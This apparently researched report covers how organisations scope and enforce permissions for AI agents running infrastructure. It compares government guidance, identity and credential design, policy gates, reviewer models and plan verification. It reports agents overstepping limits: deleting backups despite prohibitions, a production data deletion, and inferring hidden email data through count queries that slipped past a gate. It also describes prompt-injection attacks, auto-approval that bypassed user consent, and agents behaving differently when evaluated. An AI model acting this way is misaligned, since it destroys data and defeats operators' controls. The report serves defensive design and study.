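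NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant action that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. Including implicit policies makes the definition much wider, so it would probably cover the PocketOS deletion even if the rule about Git commands did not. But a policy gate can't enforce an implicit rule, so the definition is more useful for investigating accidents than for preventing them.

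Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation. According to the World Economic Forum, its recommendations depend on where the agent works, particularly on whether any single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight. A company has that control when its agent manages only its own servers, but not when its purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, because the two companies may have different spending limits and approval rules.

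The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to separate CISA principles for securely integrating AI into operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Restoring a backup can't undo physical damage, so rules written for cloud servers may not be strict enough for a power station.

### Whether any of these texts is binding

None of these texts is law. The six agencies make recommendations and accept no liability for losses from relying on them. NIST, NSA and CISA call their practices voluntary. Smith and Pai write "MUST" and "SHALL NOT" in capitals, as technical standards do, but the words apply only to those who choose to follow the draft. The IETF warns against citing any Internet-Draft except as work in progress.

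The rules can also become binding when an organisation writes them into its own policies or a customer puts them in a contract. Some laws address the same subjects. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, concerns human oversight, and the World Economic Forum says its authorisation profile can help document compliance with it. The obligation in that case comes from the Act rather than the profile.

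### Which rules recur

The table compares the three documents that give detailed rules for organisations using agents. "No" means the document has no equivalent rule, not that its writers oppose one.

| Rule | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Smith and Pai | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to what the task needs | Yes | Yes, through lists of approved actions | Yes |
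| Check high-risk actions before they run | Yes, by a person | Yes, by a person above a set risk level | Yes, by a person or fixed software rules |
| Stop the agent from extending its own authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep records that let staff reconstruct events | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop or escalate when uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provide a way to undo changes | Yes | Yes, automatically after a failed repair | Yes |
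| Begin with low-risk tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep to low-risk tasks for now | Yes | No | No |
| Require fresh proof of identity before each privileged call | Yes | No | No |
| Set numerical limits on changes per hour and day | No | Yes | No |
| Make no changes while a network is recovering by itself | No | Yes | No |
| List prohibitions that no operator can lift | No | Yes | No |
| Consider a spending limit | No | No | Yes |
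| Plan how to retire the agent | No | No | Yes |

The agreement on the first six rules is reassuring but isn't strong evidence that they work. Least privilege was already established advice when Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975, and both the agencies and the World Economic Forum draw on NIST's earlier frameworks. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, and the Forum bases its playbook on workshops and interviews. None of the three documents compares accidents in organisations that followed the rules with accidents in those that didn't.

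The rules that appear only once often reflect a particular kind of work. When part of a network fails, routers automatically work out new routes, and a repair made at the same time can disrupt the process. A rule against such repairs makes sense for routers but would be of little use to a company whose agent answers customers' emails. Numerical limits, however, would suit almost any agent that can delete things.

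### Low-risk tasks only, or freedom within limits?

The most important disagreement is about whether an agent should change production systems on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that nobody can yet predict agents' behaviour well enough to allow this. Security practices and standards are immature, agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and rules designed for human staff don't always work for software. Mistakes in the set-up also do more harm when an agent has more autonomy. Until this changes, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

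Smith and Pai note that diagnosing and fixing network faults by hand is slow and error-prone, and that the work grows with the network. Traditional automation follows rules written in advance, while a language model can reason about a fault that nobody anticipated. They argue that the policy gate, not the model, should keep the network safe from unpredictable behaviour. If the gate permits only a short list of modest repairs, the model can propose a harmful change without affecting the network.

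These safeguards address part of the agencies' worry well, but they don't help if the gate itself has a fault, or if a permitted repair does harm in circumstances the designers didn't foresee. Switching an interface off and on is usually harmless, but it can cut off a hospital if that interface carries the hospital's only working connection. The safeguards also remove some of the benefit that justified using a language model, because the model may diagnose a new kind of fault but can respond only with a repair from a fixed list.

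The two sides are closer than they first appear. Smith and Pai tell the agent to do nothing when it is unsure, because a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. The agencies accept that an agent's autonomy may grow in stages. The two sides still disagree about routine repairs with short, recoverable effects. The agencies list system resets among the actions that need approval, whereas Smith and Pai's draft lets an agent reset a live network connection without human approval.

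The case for letting an agent act alone is strongest when delay would do the most harm, the possible repairs are few and well understood, and staff can reverse a bad one. Delay does more harm when the service is down and everyone is asleep than when an engineer will see the alert within minutes. The case is weak when the agent can choose almost any action, as at PocketOS.

### Long lists without a pass mark

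An obvious objection to this kind of guidance is that it recommends many practices without saying which matter most. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend more than 100 practices and add 18 prerequisites in an appendix. One list puts the ban on agents changing their own privileges directly before advice to standardise tool descriptions and avoid persuasive language in them. Both are sensible, the second because an agent may choose a tool for its enthusiastic description. But a small company with time for only one of them would not learn from the list that the first is more urgent.

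The agencies say that strict least privilege is critical and that high-impact actions need approval, so the objection is a little unfair. They also advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company can use that classification to decide which actions to worry about, but not to decide which of the 100 practices to adopt first or when it has done enough.

The agencies do not set a pass mark because tests of agents' security are still developing, small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly reflect real use. They say these weaknesses can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

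Smith and Pai give better guidance on priorities. They put protecting management access above every other consideration, let a block list override an allow list, and prefer less disruptive repairs to more disruptive ones. An operator can also check whether an agent stayed within the limit of five repairs an hour, though compliance doesn't show that the limit is safe.

The World Economic Forum comes closest to setting a pass mark. Its process has three phases, each ending with a gate that the organisation must clear before moving on. Before an agent goes live, for example, it must have controls that it can't bypass in normal operation, and staff must have tested their ability to pause it and revoke its access. These requirements are pass-or-fail, but the Forum lets each organisation set its own thresholds for the agent's performance according to risk. Two companies could therefore clear the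 same gate with very different error rates, and a company under pressure to launch could clear it by choosing an easier threshold.

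## How are an agent's permissions scoped?

The agencies, Smith and Pai, and the World Economic Forum all want an agent's access limited to what its task needs. Someone then has to define that limit in terms software can check. The invented company wants its agent to delete old staging volumes and nothing else, and it could express that limit in at least five ways.

| Unit | A limit on `delete_volume` | What it stops | What it lets through |
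|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only the storage agent has it | Deletions by every other agent | Deletion of any volume by the storage agent |
| Argument | Only names that begin with `staging-` | Deletion of `test-import-old` | Deletion of a production volume that someone named `staging-copy` |
| Resource | Only volumes in the staging environment | Deletion of `staging-copy` too | Deletion of a staging volume that holds the only copy of something |
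| Effect | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | Loss of a volume together with its backups | Deletion of a volume that people are still using |
| Time | Only for the next 15 minutes | Use of the same permission next week | Any number of deletions in 15 minutes |

A company should usually combine these limits. Limits on resources and effects take more work than limits on tools, because the gate needs facts that don't appear in the tool call.

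### Tools and arguments

Restricting access to whole tools works for agents that don't need to delete anything. It offers little protection with the storage agent, which needs `delete_volume` for its job and could also use it to delete the customers' database.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft controls more than 20 agents that help run a cloud network across hundreds of data centres. A gate checks each request at five levels: membership of the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the arguments, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is under way. The engineers found that limits on functions were too coarse even for read-only access, because an agent that could query any device could map the entire network. Over eight months, most refusals came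 from the checks on arguments. The agents also regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated abilities.

Argument checks often compare text with a pattern. One of the Microsoft team's sample policies blocks changes to any environment whose name matches `prod-.*`, meaning "prod-" followed by anything. It would block a change to `prod-east` but not to `production-east`. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't express every constraint on meaning.

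A pattern that blocks the deletion of volumes with names beginning with "prod-" would still let an agent delete the production volume `test-import-old`. A pattern that allows deletion only for names beginning with "staging-" would protect it, so patterns work better as lists of what is allowed. Neither kind would have helped at PocketOS, where the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits.

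### Resources in a hierarchy

A volume's name is only a clue to what it is, so a better rule refers to the volume's place in the company's systems. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework for defining permissions this way. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as read, write or create, and covers everything below that place. Permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June but doesn't let the agent read July or add an event.

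The invented company could grant the action "delete" on `Environment(staging)::Volume(?)`, where the question mark stands for any volume. When the agent calls a tool, the check has three steps:

1. A "permission function", written by the application's developers, translates the call and its arguments into the resource and action it needs. For `test-import-old`, that is "delete" on `Environment(production)::Volume(test-import-old)`.
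2. The framework subtracts from this need whatever each granted permission for the same action covers. The staging permission covers none of it.
3. If anything remains, the framework refuses the call. Here the whole need remains.

Because the permission is attached to the resource, the company doesn't have to write a separate one for each tool. In Sharma and Grossman's demonstrations, the same permissions governed an agent that called programs directly and one that clicked through web pages. This matters because the most common safeguard failure in Zhong and colleagues' collection was a rule that blocked one route to a file but left another open.

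The weak point is the permission function. If it specifies access to only January's events for a call that also reads February's, the framework enforces the wrong limit and can't detect the mistake. The framework also can't compare amounts, so to allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to define them as a separate kind of resource. By convention, "write" includes changing and deleting, so permission to resize a volume would also allow erasing it unless the company defined "delete" as its own action.

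### Effects

An exact description of a resource can still leave out what an action does to it. At Railway, deleting a volume also deleted the backups stored on it. The invented company's `change_config` could also cause backups to be lost, without deleting any volume, if one of its settings controls how long the provider keeps them.

Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list what an operation may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. A contract for `delete_volume` could state that it erases the volume and every snapshot stored there. The gate could then refuse the call unless a copy existed somewhere else. That check is much closer than any rule about names to P1, the company's purpose of never permanently losing customer data.

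An effect contract can be wrong if the people who write it don't fully understand the tool. If it lists effects the tool can't have, the gate blocks harmless work, and if it omits an effect, the gate may allow real harm. A contract can also become outdated without warning, for example if a provider starts storing snapshots on the original volume but the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

### How long a grant lasts, and how much it covers

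Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them. Sharma and Grossman warn that an agent with permission to edit one calendar event could later use it to delete another event on the same date. A permission that expires after one use would prevent this, but someone must decide which permissions should expire that way. At Microsoft, elevated rights last at most eight hours, and agents can use them only through playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that people have reviewed and tested.

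An expiry time on a permission does not limit how much an agent does before then. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two other agents, each also permitted to buy one. Each buys one item, so together they buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Preventing this requires a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before acting. Checking what remains and reserving it must happen in a single step so that two agents can't claim the last item at once.

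Retries can also make an agent exceed a limit. Suppose an engineer approves one restart, and the agent's request times out. The service may already have restarted, and a retry would then interrupt customers again. Withdrawing the approval would block the retry, but it wouldn't show whether the first request took effect, or stop that request if the service had already accepted it.

### Whose authority the agent uses

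Permissions have to be granted to an identity. The agent may have its own account, use authority delegated by a person, or need both. Many organisations haven't really made this choice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit people's credentials. When several agents share a key, the provider's log can't show which one deleted a volume.

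An agent with its own account can work at any hour. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against treating agents like the ordinary service accounts that programs use. Developers tend to create long-lived credentials for these accounts, write them into configuration files and never review their permissions. PocketOS's token was created and handled in a similar way.

An agent with its own account can also become a confused deputy. A junior employee who can't delete production data might ask the agent to do it. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four related open-source systems for running agents. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions.

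The researchers then gave ten models pairs of identical requests, one authorised and one not. With no information about authority, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. They couldn't have told the requests apart, so this figure mainly measures how often they act without knowing whether a request is authorised. Given the user's permissions and the source of each instruction, they handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs. They still failed to complete more than a third of the authorised requests. Models newer than these, which date from spring 2026, may do better, but a company that gives its agent a powerful account should have software check who is making each request.

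Delegation ties the agent's authority to a person. The usual method is an "on-behalf-of" token, which identifies both the person and the program acting for them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that such tokens can record a chain of delegation without reducing the authority passed along it. If an engineer with full rights to production asks an agent to tidy up staging, and that agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent also receives the production rights unless something removes them. Otsuka and colleagues say that each step must narrow what the next agent may do.

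Microsoft's network agents need both kinds of identity, the delegating person's and their own. An agent may take an action only if the person who delegated the work is allowed to take it, the agent's own role permits it, and it fits the circumstances. A diagnostic agent working for a senior engineer therefore doesn't gain administrator rights, and a junior employee can't use an agent to exceed their own permissions.

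This arrangement works only while the person has an active session. If the invented company adopted it and a service failed at 3 a.m. with everyone logged out, the agent would have no delegated authority and couldn't restart anything. It could call `page_engineer`, but someone would have to wake up and log in before the 15 minutes in R2 ran out. The company could instead give the agent an account that can only restart one named service, but the agent would still need an engineer's approval under R1, which covers all changes to production.

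Microsoft does not let its agents change network devices or its core platform. An agent that finds a fault can hand the repair to a playbook, which has its own identity and limited permission to make changes. Even so, Malik and colleagues list incidents outside working hours as a remaining problem.

They report no unauthorised changes in eight months, and say the gate wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations, or about one or two a day at the agents' rate of roughly 450 operations daily. The absence of unauthorised changes is good evidence that the barrier held, but it reveals little about how safely agents behave when they have permission to change a network, because these agents mostly lacked that permission.

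### Credentials for a single task

An agent's credential can be short-lived, regardless of who owns the authority behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving each agent an identity document that is valid for minutes and renewed automatically. A separate token records the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and network destinations, the budget and the expiry time.

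Cloud providers already offer some of the tools needed to limit an agent's permissions. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a program can request a temporary session for an existing role and attach a policy to that session. The session permits only actions that both the role and the policy allow. When an engineer asks the invented company's agent to delete `staging-14`, a trusted program could request a session that permits only that deletion.

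The agent does not need to hold even this credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a custodian program keeps the keys, checks that the requested operation matches what the user approved, and carries it out. An agent like PocketOS's would then have no key of its own to misuse. It could still search for one, so the company would also have to remove old tokens from its files.

Short-lived credentials do less harm if they are stolen or forgotten, but they don't prevent quick mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Otsuka and colleagues note that a short-lived certificate can prove that a trusted program is running but not what it will do next.

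A restriction can also be lost when the system issues a credential for an approved action. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The credential is valid, so the mail service would deliver any message to anyone. To avoid this, everything the credential and the other controls allow must fall within what the user approved.

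### The rule for combining grants

The cloud provider issues the agent a credential, the data's owner sets a policy, and the team that built the agent may write another. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) give a rule for combining the credential and policies, which they built into a policy gate and later tested.

Let C be the set of calls the credential can carry out, S the set the owner permits, and A the set the agent's own policy permits. The calls that can take effect are at most those in all three sets:

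C ∩ S ∩ A

The owner and the agent's policy can also defer a call instead of permitting or denying it. From least to most restrictive, the three answers are permit, defer and deny, which match allow, ask and deny rules. Every call is denied by default, and only a rule from the owner can make it eligible to run. After that, the most restrictive applicable answer takes effect.

Suppose the invented company's owner policy permits deletions in staging and, following R1, defers every change to production. The storage agent's policy denies deletion of anything in production and of any volume used in the past 30 days. Someone has also added a rule that lets the agent raise the account's spending limit, which the owner policy doesn't mention.

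| Request | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `staging-14`, unused for 45 days | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Delete `staging-22`, used yesterday | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Delete `test-import-old`, in production | Defer | Deny | Deny |
| Restart the production service | Defer | Permit | Defer |
| Raise the spending limit | Deny, as no rule covers it | Permit | Deny |

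The agent's credential also limits what it can do, separately from the approval gate. If the credential covered only staging, the provider would reject a production restart even after an engineer approved it.

Under this rule, adding an agent policy can never widen access, because any call in C ∩ S ∩ A is also in C ∩ S. The same holds for the three answers if deny is 0, defer is 1 and permit is 2. When the owner's answer is s and the agent policy's is a, the result is min(s, a), which is never greater than s. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because min(s, a) equals min(a, s). In Azure SRE Agent, by contrast, an added allow rule can widen access, because it takes priority over ask rules.

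The same reasoning applies to requests that the gate can trim. If the owner lets an agent list records and the agent's policy adds a filter for one team and a cap of 100 records, the gate applies that filter along with any filter the owner set, and uses whichever cap is lower. The agent sees only the fields that both policies allow.

The proof holds only if every call passes through the gate and the platform attaches the agent's identity where the agent can't alter it. It covers one call at a time, so it doesn't limit what an agent might work out by combining several permitted answers. It also doesn't apply to changes in the owner's own policy, where a new permit rule can widen access.

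AWS combines some policies by intersection, as with its "permissions boundary", and others by union. If one policy is attached to a user and another to a resource in the same account, AWS allows an action that either policy allows, unless one explicitly denies it. An administrator who adds a policy to a resource to restrict access to it may therefore give someone new access.

Millstone and colleagues' rule is hazardous when an agent has no policy, because the agent then receives everything the owner permits. A missing policy counts as 2, and min(s, 2) is s. If the company launched a second agent and forgot to write its policy, that agent could delete `staging-22` even though people were using it the day before.

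The gate refuses calls when a policy fails to load, but not when nobody has written a policy for the agent. The company could extend default deny to this case by making the gate refuse calls from any agent without a policy.

A policy in which the owner grants too much permission is harder to fix than one that is badly formed. Millstone and colleagues say their system cannot repair a valid but mistaken limit, because software can detect badly formed rules but cannot tell what the organisation meant.

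### Fixed scopes or a new scope for each task

People can write one permission policy for an agent and use it for every task, or software can write a narrower policy for each task if it can work out what the task needs.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. A conventional program called a solver then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

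Suppose an engineer asks the invented company's agent to clear out old test data. The first policy might allow only `list_volumes`. Once the agent has the list, the model proposes permission to delete `staging-03` and `staging-14`, and the engineer approves. If an attacker had written "also delete customers-main" in a volume's description, the model might propose that permission too, but the solver would detect that it expands the policy, and the engineer could refuse it.

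Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as banking and email in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. With agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks either way. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. The 1.0% rate was measured with every expansion of the policy approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

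A simpler defence that chose tools for each task but ignored their arguments stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, which supports setting permissions more finely than by tool. However, the tests didn't involve infrastructure, and Progent can't stop harm allowed by the permissions a task needs. For example, an agent with permission to delete `staging-14` can still delete it before anyone has copied it.

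*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compared ways of limiting permissions, using 600 tasks from an invented company with 15 kinds of permission. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access an agent would have if granted everything. Adding a small model that predicted each task's needs raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of the test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions instead, only 11% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, but 42% received more than they needed.

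No version met the standard the study had set in advance for realistic use, which included leaving fewer than 10% of tasks without permissions they needed. The 84.4% figure also overstates the improvement because it counts the removal of necessary permissions as a reduction in risk, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

A better predictor would have limited benefit, because it can only grant or refuse a whole permission, and sometimes an agent should get only part of one. `database_read` alone accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk because it covered both trivial and highly sensitive data.

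Narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do but may also stop it from finishing its work. For example, a policy written for "delete old test volumes" might easily leave out `snapshot_volume`, so the agent couldn't follow R3, which requires a snapshot before deletion. If the limits are too narrow, staff may switch them off, as one Cursor user did with delete protection.

An agent sometimes needs wider permissions because of the plan it chose, not because the task requires them. For example, an agent asked to free up storage could delete old staging volumes or old production volumes, but only the second plan needs permission to change production. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that its existing permissions allow, and ask for more only if there is none. The agent could start with permission to inspect the system, which is often enough to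 choose a plan.

A company can use both fixed scopes and scopes for each task. Under the intersection rule, a task's policy can only narrow the fixed limits, so even a badly wrong guess about what the task needs can't take the agent beyond them. The fixed limits should therefore reflect the worst damage the company could accept, and the task's policy can be as tight as the work allows. This works best for jobs such as clearing storage, where an agent that lacks a permission can wait until morning to ask for it. An agent that has 15 minutes to restore a service at night needs the right permission before the outage begins.

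## Where are the rules enforced, and how well do they hold?

A permission scope has no effect until something enforces it. Suppose the invented company decides that its agent must never delete a production volume. It could write the rule into the model's instructions, program a policy gate to refuse the call, or have a second model review each action. It could also keep the cloud credential in a separate program (a broker), or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and network addresses that programs inside it can reach.

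| Place | Information it can use | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the model | Everything in the model's context, including the task | A few lines of prompt | The model misreads or overrides the rule, or the text drops out of its context |
| Policy gate | The call, its arguments and any facts the gate looks up | Writing exact rules; blocked work | A rule is missing or wrong, or a call takes another route |
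| Second model | Whatever the developers pass to it, such as the conversation and the proposed action | An extra model call for each review | It misjudges the action, perhaps in the same way as the first model |
| Broker | The call, the approval for it and the current state of the system | Delay, and a service that every change depends on | The agent has another credential, or the broker goes down |
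| Sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | Setting it up; work that needs outside access | A permitted connection carries a harmful request |

### Text that the model reads

Written rules are easy to add and can express things that software can't check, such as "never guess", but models don't follow them reliably. Many agents save notes between sessions in a memory system, and when a policy changes, some of these systems mark the old version as revoked but keep it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested agents whose memory held a revoked policy that allowed something harmful and a replacement that forbade it. They asked each agent an ordinary question on the subject and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

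The researchers tested nine models from six companies with five memory systems in nine scenarios, running ten trials of each combination. Two of the memory systems returned the revoked policy, one by default and the other only after they changed a setting. Both ranked it above the current policy. The model received only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was in force.

Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials in the four scenarios where the prompt had no rule about it, and still took it in 12.9% of trials in the other five, where the prompt explicitly forbade it.

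One scenario, backup deletion, accounts for 83 of the 116 failures in the second group. The revoked policy told agents to delete all backups if they suspected a breach, and they did so in 46.1% of trials despite the prohibition. Without this scenario, the group's failure rate falls to 4.6%. Unlike in the other scenarios, the prohibition had an exception for deletions with written approval from the chief information security officer, and the revoked policy claimed to take precedence over other rules. Shen and colleagues can't tell which feature caused the failures. If it was the exception, R1 could fail in the same way, because it also forbids something unless a person approves it.

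The study shows that a written prohibition sometimes fails, but the gap between 81.0% and 12.9% doesn't measure how much writing a rule down helps. The two groups involved different actions, and the researchers never ran the same scenario with and without its prohibition. No agent deleted the audit logs, for example, but the models might have refused even without the rule because of their training.

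Adding an instruction to disregard outdated policies reduced the rate of unsafe actions across all nine scenarios only slightly, from 43.1% to 37.2%, because the model still had to guess which policy was outdated. Removing revoked policies before the model read them reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 trials.

Even that filter stopped working once agents saved their own decisions. When an agent had chosen the unsafe action and recorded that decision in memory as a current note, the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases, even with the filter on. The figure was 7.5% when the memory system processed the notes in its usual way, which discarded most of them.

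### A policy gate tested in 3,621 trials

Redpanda Data, a software company, built the gate that combines permissions by intersection. Millstone and colleagues, who work there, tested it on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which organisations use to track work and support requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

The experiment used 71 tasks and 17 conditions, each pairing a model with a set of protections. Each task was run three times under each condition, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, all the agents had the same six written rules about handling data, and half also had the gate. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. Software logs showed whether a trial had failed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8,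 judged whether the agent had done the task.

| Outcome | No written rules | Written rules | Written rules and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
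| Agent finished allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules made agents reveal far fewer secrets in their answers but had little effect on what they read or changed. An agent can't undo a deletion, whereas it can still leave a secret it has read out of its answer. For an agent that manages infrastructure, the 5.5% rate of forbidden changes is therefore more relevant than the 57.6% figure, which mostly reflects agents reading data they shouldn't have.

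Some scenarios had more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, the gate reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9). Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points.

Some of the drop in task fulfilment from 79.1% to 60.9% was intended. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the gate was supposed to refuse or hold, and agents completed none of them with the gate on. They did what the user asked 90.0% of the time on the five tasks that the gate let through unchanged, and 71.7% of the time on the 54 where it narrowed the request or removed some of the data. The trial can't show how often the gate would get in the way of ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to act, and only five were unaffected.

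Twenty of the tasks included an attacker, played by Claude Opus 4.7, which could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gate and in 2 of 227 with the gate.

Some information still escaped. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gate, an agent gave out a protected email address it had never received, which it had worked out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, the gate hid the email field but let the agent search by it. The agent asked how many records matched "@partner", then how many matched particular names, and learned from the counts what it wasn't allowed to read. The logs recorded no failure in that trial.

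The simulated services also mishandled some searches, which affected 116 trials. Excluding these trials barely changes the result, with failures falling by 40.5 points. The larger uncertainty is how the gate would perform on live services. The trial also did not test limits on the total number of actions, or carrying out a held call after a person approves it, which the invented company would need for R1.

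### Who writes the gate's rules?

Someone has to write the exact rules that a gate needs. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let users set an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by how users state their wishes, how software turns those wishes into rules, and how the system enforces the rules. At one extreme, enforcement depends entirely on the model following the rules. Other systems enforce them with a second model, model-generated code, or ordinary software. Some prompt the user every time.

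The proposals had three main aims, and none fully achieved all three. Twelve tried to reduce users' work, for example by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven used formal specifications, which have a precise mathematical meaning. Twelve had deterministic enforcement, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Of the twelve that tried to reduce users' work, five had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications, but none had both.

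One likely reason is that people find it easiest to state rules in plain language, while a gate needs precise rules. A model can translate one into the other, but it may make mistakes. Michael and Roesner still think the combination is achievable. They also found that nobody had proved the enforcement code correct, although it is usually a small part of the agent.

The lack of this combination matters most to people without technical training. A company whose engineers can write formal rules could accept the extra work and use a system such as Progent, which enforces such rules deterministically.

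### A second model that reviews actions

A reviewing model can judge cases that no precise rule covers, such as whether deleting `test-import-old` fits the engineer's request. But it is also a language model, so hidden instructions can mislead it and its answer can vary.

Some commercial products already use automatic review to approve an agent's actions, but they don't always make this clear to users. Michael and Roesner tested five agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Claude had a permission setting called "Needs approval", which most people would take to mean their own approval. With that setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex had a separate switch for automatic review, which was off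 by default but applied to every tool in the session when turned on. These products change often, so the details may be out of date.

A reviewer can prevent harm only if it acts before the tool runs. In one part of the Redpanda trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each message from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only after the tools had finished. The agent's failure rate was 58.6%, compared with 61.9% with written rules alone, and the reviews took 930 extra model calls. The reviewer also replaced some useful answers with refusals.

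Reviewing each action before it runs should work better, and sometimes it does. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested NeMo Guardrails, a product they configured so that a model judged every proposed action. On a set of airline booking tasks, agents running on GPT-5.4 mini broke no rules in 64% of tasks with no protection and 76% with the reviewer, including tasks they didn't finish. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 82% in both cases. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agent, so the two may well have shared misunderstandings.

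An agent and its reviewer can also share bad information. When an agent in Shen and colleagues' study chose the unsafe action, a second agent with access to the same memory also chose it in 96.3% of cases, even though it had never seen the first agent's proposal and the researchers had worded its question independently. A company that wants a useful second opinion should therefore give the reviewer a separate source for the rules.

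### Checking a whole plan before it starts

A gate that looks at one call at a time may stop an agent halfway through a job, after it has already changed something. He and colleagues built SOTERIA to find such problems earlier. It works in four stages:

1. A model translates the written policy into formal rules, and people check and correct them.
2. For each task, the agent's model writes a plan that lists the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch.
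3. A program called a verifier checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to a limit.
4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another way forward.

R3, which requires a snapshot before any deletion, would look like this in the notation that SOTERIA uses:

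∀d ∈ Deletions, ∃s ∈ Snapshots: s ≺ d and volume(s) = volume(d)

The rule requires a snapshot of a volume before the agent deletes it. Before the agent touched anything, the verifier would reject a plan that deletes `staging-14` without an earlier snapshot.

Checking the plan also helps with duties, which a gate can't enforce by blocking calls. One test rule required the agent to read a file back after writing it. A reviewer could block a write but couldn't make the agent do the later read. SOTERIA can reject a plan that leaves the read out. It can't make an agent start a plan, though, so R2 still depends on something detecting the outage and calling the agent.

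The researchers tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, and work with files, documents and command lines. SOTERIA's agents broke no rules. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Tasks | Finished without breaking a rule: SOTERIA | Finished without breaking a rule: best alternative | Cost per task: SOTERIA | Cost per task: no protection |
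|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0% | 56.0% | $0.80 | $0.32 |
| Shop | 90.4% | 46.5% | $0.64 | $0.37 |
| Files and command lines | 18.6% | 11.6% | $0.43 | $0.97 |

Unprotected agents finished 30.2% of the file and command-line tasks, which are the closest to infrastructure work, if rule-breaking doesn't count against them. SOTERIA prevented violations on these tasks, but agents using it completed fewer of them.

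The monitor was mostly responsible for the absence of violations. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, agents with an unchecked plan broke 13 rules, those with a checked plan broke 10, and those with the monitor broke none. The plan mainly helped agents finish after the monitor had blocked an action.

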